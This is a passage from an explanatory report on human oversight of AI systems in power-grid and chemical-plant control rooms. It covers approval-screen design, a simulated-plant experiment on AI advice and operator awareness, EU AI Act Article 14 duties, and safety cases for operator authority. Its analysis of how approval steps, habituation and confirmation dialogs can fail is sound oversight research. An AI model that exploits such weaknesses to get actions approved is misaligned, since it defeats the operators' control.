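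The assistant also made 11 mistakes in choosing data or inputs for ordinary requests, such as retrieving solar output instead of wind. Every number in those answers was real. The answers included the data source and the time, so an attentive operator could have spotted the errors.

The test software gave the approvals in these tests, so no operator took part. There is no evidence yet on whether operators using the system would refuse a bad proposal. Mylonas and colleagues plan to compare operators working with and without the assistant in a simulated control room, and to check whether they notice when it has used the wrong data.

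The operator also needs enough time to refuse. If he does not respond within 300 seconds, the approval request expires and nothing happens. That is safe for a simulation, but it may not be for an action meant to relieve an overloaded line. In an emergency like Spain's in 2025, the first major trip would have come long before the request expired.

### What the approval screen should show

The prototype asks the operator to approve calculations, but an assistant that proposed switching would need a more informative approval screen. Suppose the operator asks for a way to relieve Line 12, and the assistant proposes opening a coupler to split a substation. The figures below are invented.

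| The screen shows | Example | What the operator can check |
|---|---|---|
| The request next to the exact action | "Relieve Line 12 without touching South substation"; open the coupler at North substation at 14:10 | Whether the assistant understood him |
| The age and completeness of the data | Readings from 14:02; one line's status unconfirmed | Whether the simulation matches the real grid |
| The effect of acting and of doing nothing | Worst loading after a failure: Line 12 falls from 112% to 91%, Line 15 rises from 80% to 97% | Whether the action moves the problem elsewhere |
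| The main drawback | Two power stations would depend on fewer lines | Whether the risk is acceptable |
| How to reverse it | Close the coupler remotely; about two minutes | Whether he can recover from a mistake |
| The time left and what happens without an answer | Decide by 14:20; otherwise nothing changes | Whether he has time to investigate |

The unconfirmed line would be a good reason to telephone before approving, because a line wrongly shown as in service disabled MISO's software in 2003.

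The governance layer should fill in the table from the simulator and the checked inputs. If the language model wrote the table, the same error could affect both the action and its description. The model could still add an explanation, clearly labelled as its own. The screen should also make refusing as easy as approving and let the operator change the proposal, who may agree with the switching but want it done ten minutes later.

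Operators must be able to read the whole screen in the time available. Actions needed within seconds should be automatic, as Bainbridge recommended, with no approval step.

Frequent requests for approval can also make operators less careful. Someone who has to approve dozens of harmless calculations may start pressing "OK" out of habit, a risk NERC has described too. A line-failure simulation that changes nothing on the grid could run without approval, so that operators would know a prompt meant a real change to the grid was about to happen.

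## A simulated chemical plant: what AI advice did to operators' awareness and performance

The tests of the Greek grid assistant included no operators, so they could not show how advice affects them. Researchers from Politecnico di Torino, Technological University Dublin and their industrial partners studied this with 92 people in a simulated chemical plant. Participants who received AI advice reacted to faults much sooner than those who did not, but scored lower on questions about what was happening in the plant.

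### Four control rooms and three faults

The simulated plant makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. It has 80 alarms, including some irrelevant ones that the researchers added as a nuisance. Most participants were master's students in chemical engineering, and a few were university staff. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, report that each person had an hour of training followed by an hour of dealing with faults. The researchers divided the participants into four groups:

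| Group | Alarms | Written procedures | AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsorted | On paper | No |
| 2 | Sorted by priority | On paper | No |
| 3 | Sorted by priority | On screen | No |
| 4 | Sorted by priority | On screen | Yes |

Only the advice separates groups 3 and 4, so a comparison between them shows its effect.

All participants faced the same three faults, in order of difficulty. In the tank fault, the automatic control of nitrogen flowing into the methanol tank fails. The pump keeps drawing methanol out, the pressure drops, and air may enter the tank and form a flammable mixture. The participant has to set the nitrogen flow by hand. In the supply fault, the main nitrogen source fails. The participant has to switch to a backup that takes two minutes to start, and slow the pump in the meantime.

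The cooling fault is the hardest because nobody can repair it from the control room. The participant has to call a supervisor, who sends a colleague to the equipment. Until the 18th minute, the participant must keep the reactor from overheating while alarms flood in.

### How the adviser chose a number

*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) describes an adviser that combines two programs. One is a dynamic influence diagram, a network of probabilities that links the operator's possible actions to the state of the plant and the cost of what might go wrong. The researchers built most of it from the plant's physical equations.

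The diagram detects faults by looking for readings that rarely occur together. For readings *e₁*, *e₂* and so on, it calculates

*conflict = log [P(e₁) × P(e₂) × … / P(e₁, e₂, …)]*

Suppose the automatic control is on 90% of the time and the nitrogen flow is low 10% of the time. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide 9% of the time. If they actually coincide only 1% of the time, the ratio is 9 and its logarithm is positive, which signals a conflict. The program then checks whether assuming a fault, such as a broken flow controller, removes the conflict.

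Once it has a diagnosis, the diagram forecasts the next ten minutes in one-minute steps and compares the possible actions. The value of an action *a* is

*EU(a) = Σ P(h | e) × U(a, h)*

where *h* is a possible state of the plant, *e* stands for the readings, and *U* is the value of the outcome. A tank explosion, for instance, counts as a loss of about $1 million.

The diagram works with ranges because exact values would make the calculation too slow. For the tank fault, it recommended switching the nitrogen valve to manual and setting the flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour (m³/h), instead of the usual 4 or so. The other program, trained by reinforcement learning to keep the plant close to its set points, proposed 5.6 m³/h, which the adviser displayed because it was inside the range. If the program had proposed 7.5 m³/h, the participant would have seen only the range.

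The check limits the harm a learned program can do when nobody can inspect its reasoning, much like the fixed rules around the AI at Yokkaichi. But if the diagram's assessment of the fault is wrong, the range and any value inside it could be wrong too, and the check does not protect against this. The operator would then have to notice the mistake, using an understanding of the plant that does not come from the advice.

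### Measuring workload and awareness

After each fault, participants filled in the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), rating mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. The workload score is the average of the six ratings.

They also completed the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), in which people rate their own awareness on ten scales. The usual score is

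*SART = understanding − (demand − supply)*

where demand reflects how complex and changeable the situation seemed, and supply reflects how much attention the person had available. The weakness of this method is that someone who has misread the situation may find it simple and give himself a high score.

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) tests awareness more directly by having an observer ask questions while the simulation runs. In this study, the observer did so three times during each fault, and the researchers scored the answers for monitoring, planning and intervention. Some participants found the questions intrusive, especially when they were short of time or facing many alarms.

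### Faster reactions, but no fewer failures

Mietkiewicz and colleagues published the main comparison in February 2024. It covers 48 people, 23 without advice and 25 with it, although a later paper lists 23 people in every group. The times below are measured from the start of the fault and averaged over 21 people in each group.

| Fault and action | Without advice (seconds) | With advice (seconds) | Statistically significant? |
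|---|---:|---:|---|
| Tank: switch the nitrogen valve to manual | 276 | 107 | Yes |
| Tank: finish setting the flow | 339 | 259 | No |
| Supply: switch the nitrogen valve to manual | 267 | 63 | Yes |
| Supply: switch to the backup | 361 | 155 | Yes |
| Cooling: switch the cooling water to manual | 190 | 117 | No |

In the supply fault, the advice saved more than three minutes, a large improvement, but some of that may have come from the warning rather than the recommendation. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* that the adviser could show the cause of a predicted failure before any alarm sounded. No group received this early warning without the recommendation, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

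The faster reactions did not clearly prevent failures. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) reanalysed all four groups and found no significant difference in failure rates between groups 3 and 4 for any fault. Almost everyone solved the tank fault with or without advice. But in the supply fault, the advice group had less serious consequences, on a scale from a safe tank to an implosion. It also had fewer alarms in both easier faults.

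The evidence that advice reduced workload is weak. Mietkiewicz and colleagues conclude that it did, but the overall NASA-TLX scores did not differ significantly, and of the six ratings, only frustration was significantly lower. If the ratings were independent and advice had no effect, there would be about a 26% chance of at least one significant difference.

The 2024 paper also cites lower heart rates as a sign of reduced stress. But *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed data from 41 participants, adjusting for each person's baseline, and found no significant differences in pulse, skin temperature or the skin's electrical activity. Pupils were significantly smaller in the advice group, by 5% to 9%, which usually indicates less mental effort. But pupils also react to light, and eye-tracking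 showed that people with advice looked at different parts of the screen. Even if they were making less effort, the reason could be either that the task had become easier or that they were thinking less about the plant.

### Lower awareness, but different questions

Participants with advice rated their own awareness about as highly as those without it, but they scored significantly lower on the SPAM questions overall and on the monitoring and intervention questions. Their planning scores were also lower, but not significantly.

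Taken at face value, these results are worrying because people who received advice knew less about the plant but didn't feel less informed. An operator who doesn't realise that he has lost track has no reason to call a colleague or check another screen. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that working through a full procedure takes longer but teaches people more about the situation. The adviser's instructions were shorter and contained only the necessary actions.

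But the two groups answered different questions. According to Amazu and colleagues (2024), participants without advice were asked which alarm to check first and why a particular alarm had sounded. Those with advice were asked what the AI's suggestion was about and whether it was clear what they should do and why. Observers usually asked the first question around the sixth minute, but in the advice group they asked it as early as the second, when participants had less time to work out what was happening. Some of the difference in scores may therefore come from the test itself. A fairer comparison would ask everyone the same questions at the same time, including some about parts of the plant that the advice did not mention.

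The same problem affects a result that seems to favour the adviser. Abbas and colleagues found that, within the advice group, people who followed the suggested values more closely had higher SPAM scores. Good advice may have helped them understand the plant, but paying attention to the advice would also make questions about it easier to answer. The abstract reports that awareness increased, although the paper's comparison between the groups shows lower scores with advice.

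In the 2025 reanalysis, low self-ratings of awareness on SART were strongly associated with failure, while SPAM scores added nothing useful to the prediction. However, participants filled in SART after the fault was over, and the researchers had added a message telling them whether they had succeeded. Those who failed may have rated their awareness lower because of that message.

### How people used the advice

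Several participants did not notice a suggestion straight away. Some accidentally skipped essential steps in the advice and failed to solve the problem. Many preferred the on-screen procedures, and some turned to the AI only when they realised they had no time to follow a procedure in full.

Participants had trouble following the AI adviser and the procedure at the same time. The two covered much of the same material in different ways, so participants sometimes thought they conflicted. When this happened, they tended to stop using the AI. They were clearly able to reject its advice in practice, but they often did so because they were confused rather than because they judged it to be wrong.

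Other mistakes had nothing to do with AI. One participant pressed the emergency shutdown button while trying to close a window, because both buttons were blue. The controls an operator needs in order to act can therefore also be too easy to use by accident.

Amazu and colleagues (2024) recommend that operators use their own judgement first and choose when to see the AI's suggestion. This would probably help them stay aware of what the plant is doing, but it could lose much of the benefit of the AI's speed. One compromise would be to show the early warning immediately but hide the recommended action until the operator asks for it. The researchers tested neither arrangement.

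### When the alarms flooded in

Participants needed the most help with the cooling fault, but the advice helped them less there than in the other scenarios. Amazu and colleagues (2025) used two statistical models to estimate each group's chance of success, and the group with the highest estimate differed between the models.

| Support during the cooling fault | Bayesian network | Logistic regression |
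|---|---:|---:|
| Unsorted alarms, paper procedures | 22% | 31% |
| Prioritised alarms, paper procedures | 52% | 38% |
| Prioritised alarms, on-screen procedures | 36% | 43% |
| Prioritised alarms, on-screen procedures, AI advice | 31% | 45% |

The disagreement probably comes from how the models treat the groups. The logistic regression gives the type of support a single coefficient, as if the four groups were evenly spaced steps on one scale. It therefore tends to produce a steady rise or fall across the groups and would have difficulty showing the second group as the best. The Bayesian network can pick out a single group, but its estimates are unstable with so few people. Its figures of 52% and 31% represent about 12 successes among 23 people and six or seven among 21, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

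In direct comparisons, prioritising the alarms significantly reduced failures in the cooling fault, but adding AI advice did not. People with AI advice kept the temperature under control for less time on average, 680 seconds against 788, though this difference was not significant either. Sorting alarms by priority, which the alarm standards already call for, is much simpler than installing an AI adviser.

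The number of alarms and the type of fault were the best predictors of failure in both models. Reaction time, which advice had improved most, did not help predict failure in either. A participant who quickly switched a valve to manual could still choose the wrong setting or overlook the next problem.

Human advice did not work much better during the flood. The supervisor told participants to concentrate only on the reactor alarm, but none of them focused on it alone.

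### Students, experts and automation bias

All five papers on the experiment come from overlapping teams and use the same participants, so they are not independent evidence. Two of the researchers worked for Hugin Expert, whose software they used to build the influence diagram. The participants had never worked as control-room operators and had an hour of training, which is very little for a system with 80 alarms.

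The papers report no test in which the researchers deliberately gave wrong advice, but the adviser's first suggestion sometimes failed. In the cooling fault, it first recommended a manual adjustment that had no effect, then advised the participant to call the supervisor. In the supply fault, it first identified the flow controller as the cause, then changed its diagnosis after ten seconds. The adviser corrected itself in both cases, so participants did not have to overrule it.

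Abbas and colleagues treated the learned program's values as "ideally optimal" and counted any departure from them as an error. This is reasonable when the program is right, but an operator who correctly rejected a bad value would also be marked as wrong. Accepting the advice was nearly always the right decision, so the experiment cannot show whether participants suffered from automation bias.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compared 37 studies of AI assistance in other fields, such as medicine and education. Many found automation bias, while others found little or none. The results conflicted even for experts who received a single recommendation and could accept or reject it. Ziadeh and Knoche report that overloaded users either defer to the AI to save effort or stop using it, and that researchers do not yet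 know why people react differently. The Turin participants who returned to the procedures fit the second pattern.

The survey also describes "customisation bias", in which people trust a system too much because they feel that its output reflects their own input. The proposed GridOptions design could create this bias, because operators would set conditions for the software's search and might then examine the resulting plans less critically.

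An experienced operator would be more likely to notice that a recommended flow made no sense, but would also have stronger habits and might ignore good advice. The eight TenneT employees who tested GridOptions were its actual users, but their test contained no poor plan either. For nuclear plants, Abbas and colleagues cite an experiment in which software that helped people find the right procedure cut errors by 25%. The 32 participants were graduate students, and Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) point out that the experiment did not measure awareness.

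### Predicting when the operator will fail

The Turin researchers also want software to detect when an operator is struggling. The Bayesian network correctly classified 89.5% of results as success or failure, compared with about 72% for guessing success every time. But it used totals for the whole exercise, including alarms that may have sounded because the participant was already failing, and a control room would need the prediction earlier.

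Abbas and colleagues therefore trained another model on the sequence of plant readings, alarms and operator actions. They report 95.8% accuracy for the cooling fault and say the model often predicted failure well in advance. They have not yet tested whether its warnings would help operators.

Abbas and colleagues propose that when the model predicts an operator will fail, the software could offer to take over part of the task, and would do so only if the operator confirmed. This keeps the final decision with a human, but with the same person the model predicts will fail. An overloaded operator might approve the takeover without considering it, or miss the request, as several participants missed the adviser's suggestions. The researchers also suggest giving decision support to a supervisor instead. A supervisor with fewer alarms to answer would have more time to judge whether the software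 should take over, but the researchers warn that sharing information about an operator's mental state raises ethical problems.

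## What the EU AI Act and North American grid guidance require of human oversight

Participants in the Turin experiment were free to refuse the adviser's suggestions, but that did not ensure that they understood the plant well enough to know when to refuse. The European Union's AI Act will require more than the freedom to refuse. Companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems will have to design them so that a person can oversee them effectively, and companies that use them will have to assign oversight to someone with the training and authority to do it. North American grid companies have official guidance on human oversight of AI, but there appears to be no binding NERC or FERC rule specifically about it.

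### Which control-room software is high-risk

Annex III of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists the high-risk uses. For infrastructure, it covers AI intended as a "safety component" in managing critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The 2024 text defines a safety component as a component that performs a safety function, or whose failure would endanger people's health and safety or property.

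The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the rules, describe a narrower group than the definition does. These systems, such as water-pressure monitoring, directly protect infrastructure or people, but the infrastructure can function without them. Recitals help courts interpret a law but are not binding on their own, so the status of a system that fits the definition but not the recital is uncertain.

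A provider, the company that develops a system and supplies it or puts it into use, can also claim an exemption if it shows that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because the system only does preparatory work and does not materially influence decisions. The provider must document its reasoning and give regulators that documentation on request.

A congestion adviser such as TenneT's GridOptions might not count as AI under the Act. The Act covers software that infers from its inputs how to produce its outputs, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude some conventional optimisation. The first version of GridOptions searches for plans without machine learning. A successor that learned from data would probably count as AI, and the grid could run without it, as the recital requires. Whether it would protect the grid "directly" is less clear, because a bad plan could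 overload a line only if both the operator and TenneT's usual grid software missed the problem.

The provider has some influence over whether a system counts as a safety component, because the EU AI Act judges a system by its intended purpose, which the provider states in its instructions and sales material. A tool for "reducing redispatch costs" sounds less like a safety component than a tool for "preventing overloads", even if the code is identical.

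The exemption also gives providers an incentive to argue that their advisory software does not materially influence decisions because the operator always makes them. If regulators accepted this argument, a provider would no longer have to ensure that the operator could exercise real judgment, as long as he nominally made the decision. Regulators would have good reason to reject it for a tool like GridOptions, since an operator is unlikely to choose a plan that the software never showed him.

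A load forecast is less likely to be high-risk, but that depends on how it is used. Suppose software predicts demand of 10,000 MW, actual demand is 10,400 MW, and operators hold 600 MW in reserve. The forecast is preparatory work for a person, and the error costs money but endangers nobody. If another program had used the forecast to cut the reserve to 300 MW without an operator's approval, the forecast would be helping to control the grid, which would be 100 MW short.

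The learned valve controller at Yokkaichi would fall outside this part of Annex III even if the plant were in Europe, because making synthetic rubber is not a listed activity. It could still be high-risk as a safety component of a product, such as pressure equipment, that EU product law requires an outside body to assess. In a district heating plant, the same controller would be in a listed sector. The recital would count against including it, since the plant needs something to move the valves, but the definition would count in favour if a wrong move could injure someone. The controller is therefore not clearly covered, although it acts without asking anyone and so leaves the operator the least opportunity to object.

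The European Commission has published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. Until it completes them, providers will have to make many judgements about classification themselves.

### The duties in Article 14

Article 14 requires systems to be designed for human oversight, according to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, so a provider cannot comply merely by telling customers to have someone check the output. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 14 Human Oversight*. These include risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which arguably covers an operator who approves proposals out of habit.

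The provider must build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, or identify measures for the user to put in place. These measures must suit the risk, the setting and the system's autonomy, so a system that controls valves needs stronger measures than one that only advises the operator. They must enable the person overseeing the system to do five things. The first column below paraphrases the Act, and the other two suggest what each duty could involve in a control room.

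| The overseer must be able to | The provider could build | The user could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it and notice faults | A warning when data are old or unlike the training data | Training, and a workload that leaves time to watch |
| Remain aware of automation bias | A display of the evidence against each recommendation | Practice with recommendations that are wrong |
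| Interpret the output correctly | The time, unit and source of every figure | Training in what the figures leave out |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | A refusal button as easy to use as the approval button | Permission to refuse without asking a manager |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | A stop control and a defined safe state | Staff who can run the process by hand |

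In 2003, MISO staff would have had difficulty meeting the duty to understand and monitor their software, because they did not know that its model of the grid was out of date. A provider can give a general warning that its system depends on accurate data, but operators need to know when the current data are wrong.

The duty on automation bias requires the provider only to help people stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations, and someone who is aware of it can still accept a bad one. An on-screen warning would be the easiest way to comply. Occasional drills with wrong recommendations would be more useful because they would show whether the operator notices the errors.

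Operators can also misinterpret a system's output when every figure in it is accurate. A source label could have revealed when the Greek grid assistant chose the wrong data, but not that its simulator made a crude assumption about where demand was. Operators would have had to learn about that assumption from the instructions or in training.

The power to override depends on the employer as much as on the software, as the operators' phone calls at Yokkaichi showed. The Act addresses this in Article 26, which applies to the company using the system. According to the compliance guide *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*, the provider supplies stop buttons, control mechanisms and clear outputs, and the company appoints people with "competence, training and authority". Under that rule, an operator who has to ask a manager before pressing the stop button would lack the authority the job requires.

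An operator may be unable to reverse the effects of an output. He can usually close a coupler after opening it, but he cannot undo an hour without electricity for the customers he disconnected. The operator therefore has to be able to refuse such actions before they are taken.

A system that only gives advice is simple to stop, because the operator can ignore it and work without it. When operators stop a system that controls valves, like the one at Yokkaichi, they have to take over its work, so even a working stop button is of little use unless the company using the system keeps them practiced in manual control.

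None of the five abilities concerns time. A designer could give the operator clear information, a refusal button and full authority, and still have the software make six changes every five minutes. Article 14 does require oversight to be effective, so a regulator could argue that an operator without enough time to intervene cannot provide it. But unlike the American nuclear rule, which compares the time available with the time operators need, the article does not give designers a number to meet.

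Article 14 also has a stricter rule that requires two people to separately confirm a result before anyone acts on it. According to *Article 14*, an annotated online edition, that rule concerns the identification of people, so it does not apply to control rooms.

### Self-assessment and the 2027 deadline

For infrastructure systems in Annex III, the provider assesses its own compliance, and no outside body has to test the system or watch an operator use it. The provider checks its quality management, examines its technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and confirms that it designed the system and will monitor it as the documents describe. It then signs a declaration and adds the CE mark, the label for products that meet EU rules.

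Regulators can demand the documents later and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company, which gives companies a reason to take self-assessment seriously. But British fuel depots also assessed themselves, and they counted operators as safety barriers, often without evidence from their own site. A provider could similarly declare that operators can override its system even if it has never measured whether they do so in time.

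TenneT helped develop GridOptions and uses it in its own control room. If the tool were classed as high-risk, TenneT could be both provider and user, with no customer to question its assessment. It would then control the design, the training and the operator's job description, which would make problems easier to fix but also easier to overlook. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published a guideline on human oversight that companies in that position could use.

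High-risk systems must also record events automatically, and users must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. This should help with the missing records that Wilden reported at most utilities, although that report is one expert's judgement, not a survey. But logs may only partly solve the problem, because a log could record that the system recommended opening a coupler at 14:10 without preserving the forecast it used or the plans it rejected. An investigator would need those to judge whether the operator had any reason to refuse.

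These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, including those for critical infrastructure, the National Law Review reports. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, they apply from 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

Many systems may remain exempt even after the duties begin. The Act exempts systems already in use on that date unless their design later changes significantly, except for systems for public authorities, which have a separate deadline. A grid company that installed an adviser in November 2027 might never have to show that its operators could oversee it, as long as it made no significant design changes. This also gives companies a reason to put off improvements, including ones that would help the operator.

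### Advice for North American grids

NERC's November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time grid operations reaches similar conclusions but creates no duties. NERC wrote that the operator "should have the final input" and that keeping a human in the loop takes design work, or the human will be there "in name only". A company that ignored this advice would not break a NERC standard by doing so, but its general duty to keep the grid reliable would still apply whatever software it used.

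The white paper deals with a problem that a right of approval alone does not solve, but "final input" is ambiguous when several programs act in sequence. An operator may approve a switching plan after software has chosen the forecast, filtered the alarms and removed most of the options. The operator then gives the final input, although the earlier steps have largely determined the result.

NERC's binding cybersecurity standards could make some AI systems difficult to introduce. *AI in the Control Room*, from HSI, a company that sells training to utilities, points out that the standards were not written for AI that keeps learning or changes often. They require companies to authorise and record changes to important software, which is feasible for a model that engineers retrain twice a year but would be difficult for one that adjusts itself every hour. This restriction exists for security, but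 it also helps operators, who can learn how a system behaves only if it stays the same for long enough.

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), its Australian counterpart and agencies from several other countries published more detailed advice, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the equipment and software that monitor or control physical processes. The four principles are to understand the AI, consider whether the process needs it, establish governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely.

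The agencies advise against letting language models make safety decisions. They also warn that staff who depend on AI may lose their manual skills, and they prefer designs that send data out of the control network over designs that let outside software in. An assistant that can read the grid's measurements but has no connection to its switches cannot open a breaker by mistake, even if the operator approves the action. This separation protects the equipment better than an approval step does, but the assistant could still mislead an operator into opening the breaker.

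New York's regulators are still trying to find out what AI the state's utilities use. Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, reported that the state's Public Service Commission issued an order on 17 September opening an audit, which has no findings yet. The order gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their policies for it, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, a collection that includes Walton's article. The commission will compare those policies with commonly accepted AI governance frameworks.

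The order covers much more than the EU's high-risk category. It defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives that people set. A load forecast would count, and GridOptions probably would too. Utilities must report twice a year and specify whether each system uses classical machine learning or generative AI (The News International, *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use*, 2026).

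The uses that utilities and regulators have described so far, such as predicting outages, inspecting equipment and answering customers, are mostly outside the control room. An inventory would still help accident investigators know which systems to ask about. It would be more useful for judging the operator's authority if utilities also had to report how often staff rejected each system's recommendations, a figure missing from the accounts of Yokkaichi. The commission could use that figure to decide which systems to examine.

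### Who takes the blame

Some critics think that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Elish called the human in such a system a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, even with little control over what happened, and this protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

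Three Mile Island was one of Elish's examples. The President's Commission investigated what caused the crew's mistake, but it had the time and legal powers to do so. A company's internal report on a smaller incident may only identify who approved the action.

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to the phrase "human in the loop" itself, comparing its use to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. The phrase can mean that someone receives information, as when a colleague keeps you "in the loop", or that someone controls what happens next. A company can give a person only information and let the public assume that person has control.

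They also describe legal incentives to include a human who does very little. Some rights under the EU's data protection law apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so adding a person can remove the protection. They quote Green's 2022 argument that oversight policies let government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability" for the resulting harm.

Part of this criticism does not apply to control rooms. Wilson and colleagues argue that most decision systems contain no real loop, because the result does not return to where the information came from, but they accept that Sheridan's supervisory control is an exception. A grid operator who opens a coupler can see the loading change on screen and close it again if the result is bad, whereas a bank employee who approves a computer's refusal of a loan may never learn whether it was right.

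They cite more troubling evidence on performance from a review of more than a hundred studies by Vaccaro and colleagues. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision-making tasks. Where the AI was better than the people, adding people reduced performance. As AI advisers improve, an operator's corrections could therefore do more harm than good on average.

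But an average can hide the reason for having an operator. Suppose, using invented figures, that an adviser proposes 1,000 switching plans, of which ten are dangerous. The operator catches five of these but also rejects 15 good plans, which raises the number of wrong decisions from ten to 20. If a dangerous plan costs €1 million on average and an unnecessary refusal costs €20,000 in redispatch, he has still reduced the total cost from €10 million to €5.3 million. With less serious failures or more false refusals, he could have increased it. A company would need its own figures to know whether its operators were helping.

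The best reply to the critics is that blame would still be a problem without a human decision-maker. If no particular person is responsible for a decision, the company can blame the software for the damage, and the software's supplier can blame the way the company used it. When a named person has the authority to refuse, investigators know where to start. The requirement also forces designers to include a way to stop the system, which they might otherwise leave out because it adds cost and complexity.

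The AI Act places duties on the provider and the company using the system, but none on the employee operating it. If an operator approved a bad plan because the screen hid its main drawback, the provider may have breached Article 14. If the operator had no training, the employer may have breached Article 26. The operator's inability to intervene would then be evidence against the companies. The Act does not prevent internal disciplinary hearings, however, so the employer could still blame the operator in one.

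The reply is convincing for GridOptions, where operators have hours to choose, and for the column at Yokkaichi, provided someone can still run it by hand. It fails for equipment that must act within seconds, such as automatic shunt reactors on the Spanish grid. Making the operator on shift the overseer of such equipment would only create someone to blame. The engineer who approved the settings should be responsible, because that person would have had weeks to test them and the authority to keep the equipment out of service.

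## Testing whether an operator can really decide

The EU AI Act requires effective human oversight but sets no test for operators to pass. A company that wants to show a regulator, or itself, that its oversight is effective can write a safety case. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, by Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues at the University of York (2026), defines a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting.

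A safety case consists of claims, evidence and an argument that connects them. A claim is a statement that could be false, such as "this car stops within 40 metres on a wet road". The evidence might be the results of braking tests. The argument is the reasoning for why that evidence is good enough, for example why results from one test track apply to other roads. Engineers often draw the case as a tree, with the main claim at the top, narrower claims below it and evidence at the end of each branch. Hawkins and colleagues also mark the points where the case's writers must justify their confidence, for example that they have found all the hazards.

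The York guidance treats handing control to a person as one possible response when an autonomous system meets conditions it was not designed for. Besides the inattention and lost skill that Bainbridge described, Hawkins and colleagues warn that the person may take too long or not know who is in control. The person may also override a system that is behaving safely, as Frederick did at Three Mile Island.

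### A safety case for one operator

Suppose an AI adviser proposes switching plans for a power grid, the operator approves or refuses them, and software carries out the approved ones. The claim "the operator can detect and stop a harmful recommendation in time" is too vague to test. A testable version would be "When the adviser proposes a plan that would overload a line after a single failure, the operator stops it within ten minutes at least nine times out of ten, including at night with the smallest permitted crew." The time limit and success rate are assumptions for this example. A company would have to justify its own, because the York guidance leaves the definition of "sufficiently safe" to others.

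The main claim then divides into one narrower claim for each of the five conditions for effective authority:

| Condition | Claim | Test | Result that would disprove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to act | The operator may refuse a plan without asking anyone | In a drill, a manager presses him to accept a plan he has refused | He gives way or asks for permission |
| Information | Evidence of the harm reaches his desk from a source other than the adviser | Engineers feed the adviser an outdated reading | Every screen repeats the same reading |
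| Understanding | He can tell harmful plans from good ones | He judges a mixture of both | He misses too many harmful plans or refuses too many good ones |
| Time | He can finish within ten minutes | Observers time him during a busy shift | Too many attempts take longer |
| Means of action | He can stop a plan even if his screen fails | Trainers disable his workstation on a simulator | The plan goes ahead |

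*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out similar preconditions for oversight but separates noticing a warning sign from interpreting it. This distinction helps explain why an operator failed a drill. An operator who never looked at the conflicting reading may need a better display, while one who saw it and explained it away needs training. Gaube and colleagues also applied their framework to a hiring system and found that responsibility could end up with neither of its two official overseers. Two operators who share one adviser could each assume that the other is checking it, so a drill should involve the whole crew.

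The timing test should run until the plan can no longer take effect, not just until the operator first reacts. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers who took over from an automated car needed about 35 seconds to steer steadily. Average times can also hide failures. If 30 drills average six minutes but four exceed the ten-minute limit, the operator ran out of time in 13% of them and the claim fails.

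A company could choose the scenarios using CRIOP, a method for checking control rooms that the Norwegian oil and gas industry has used since 2003. According to *MAS*, a project description from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, CRIOP combines a review against good practice with an analysis of how specific scenarios would unfold. Talking through scenarios can help the company find situations worth timing, but it doesn't replace timing a crew.

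Finally, the company has to test all five conditions together. If each one holds 98% of the time and they fail independently, all five hold only about 90% of the time (0.98⁵), which barely supports the main claim. Separate tests would also miss interactions between the conditions. For example, an operator might understand the plan when he has an hour to study it but not when he has ten minutes.

### When the operator loses the screen

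An attack on Ukrainian power companies in December 2015 shows why the means of action needs its own test. Attackers remotely operated circuit breakers at three regional companies and cut off about 225,000 customers, according to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*. A Wired article that Low (2016) reposted describes an operator who watched his cursor move by itself, click to open a substation's breakers and then confirm the command. His mouse did not respond, and the computer then logged him out.

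This operator could see what was happening, knew it was wrong, and still had the right to stop it, but he had no working control. The confirmation box offered no protection, because whoever controlled the screen could also answer it. An approval step has the same weakness if the approval travels through the system that has failed.

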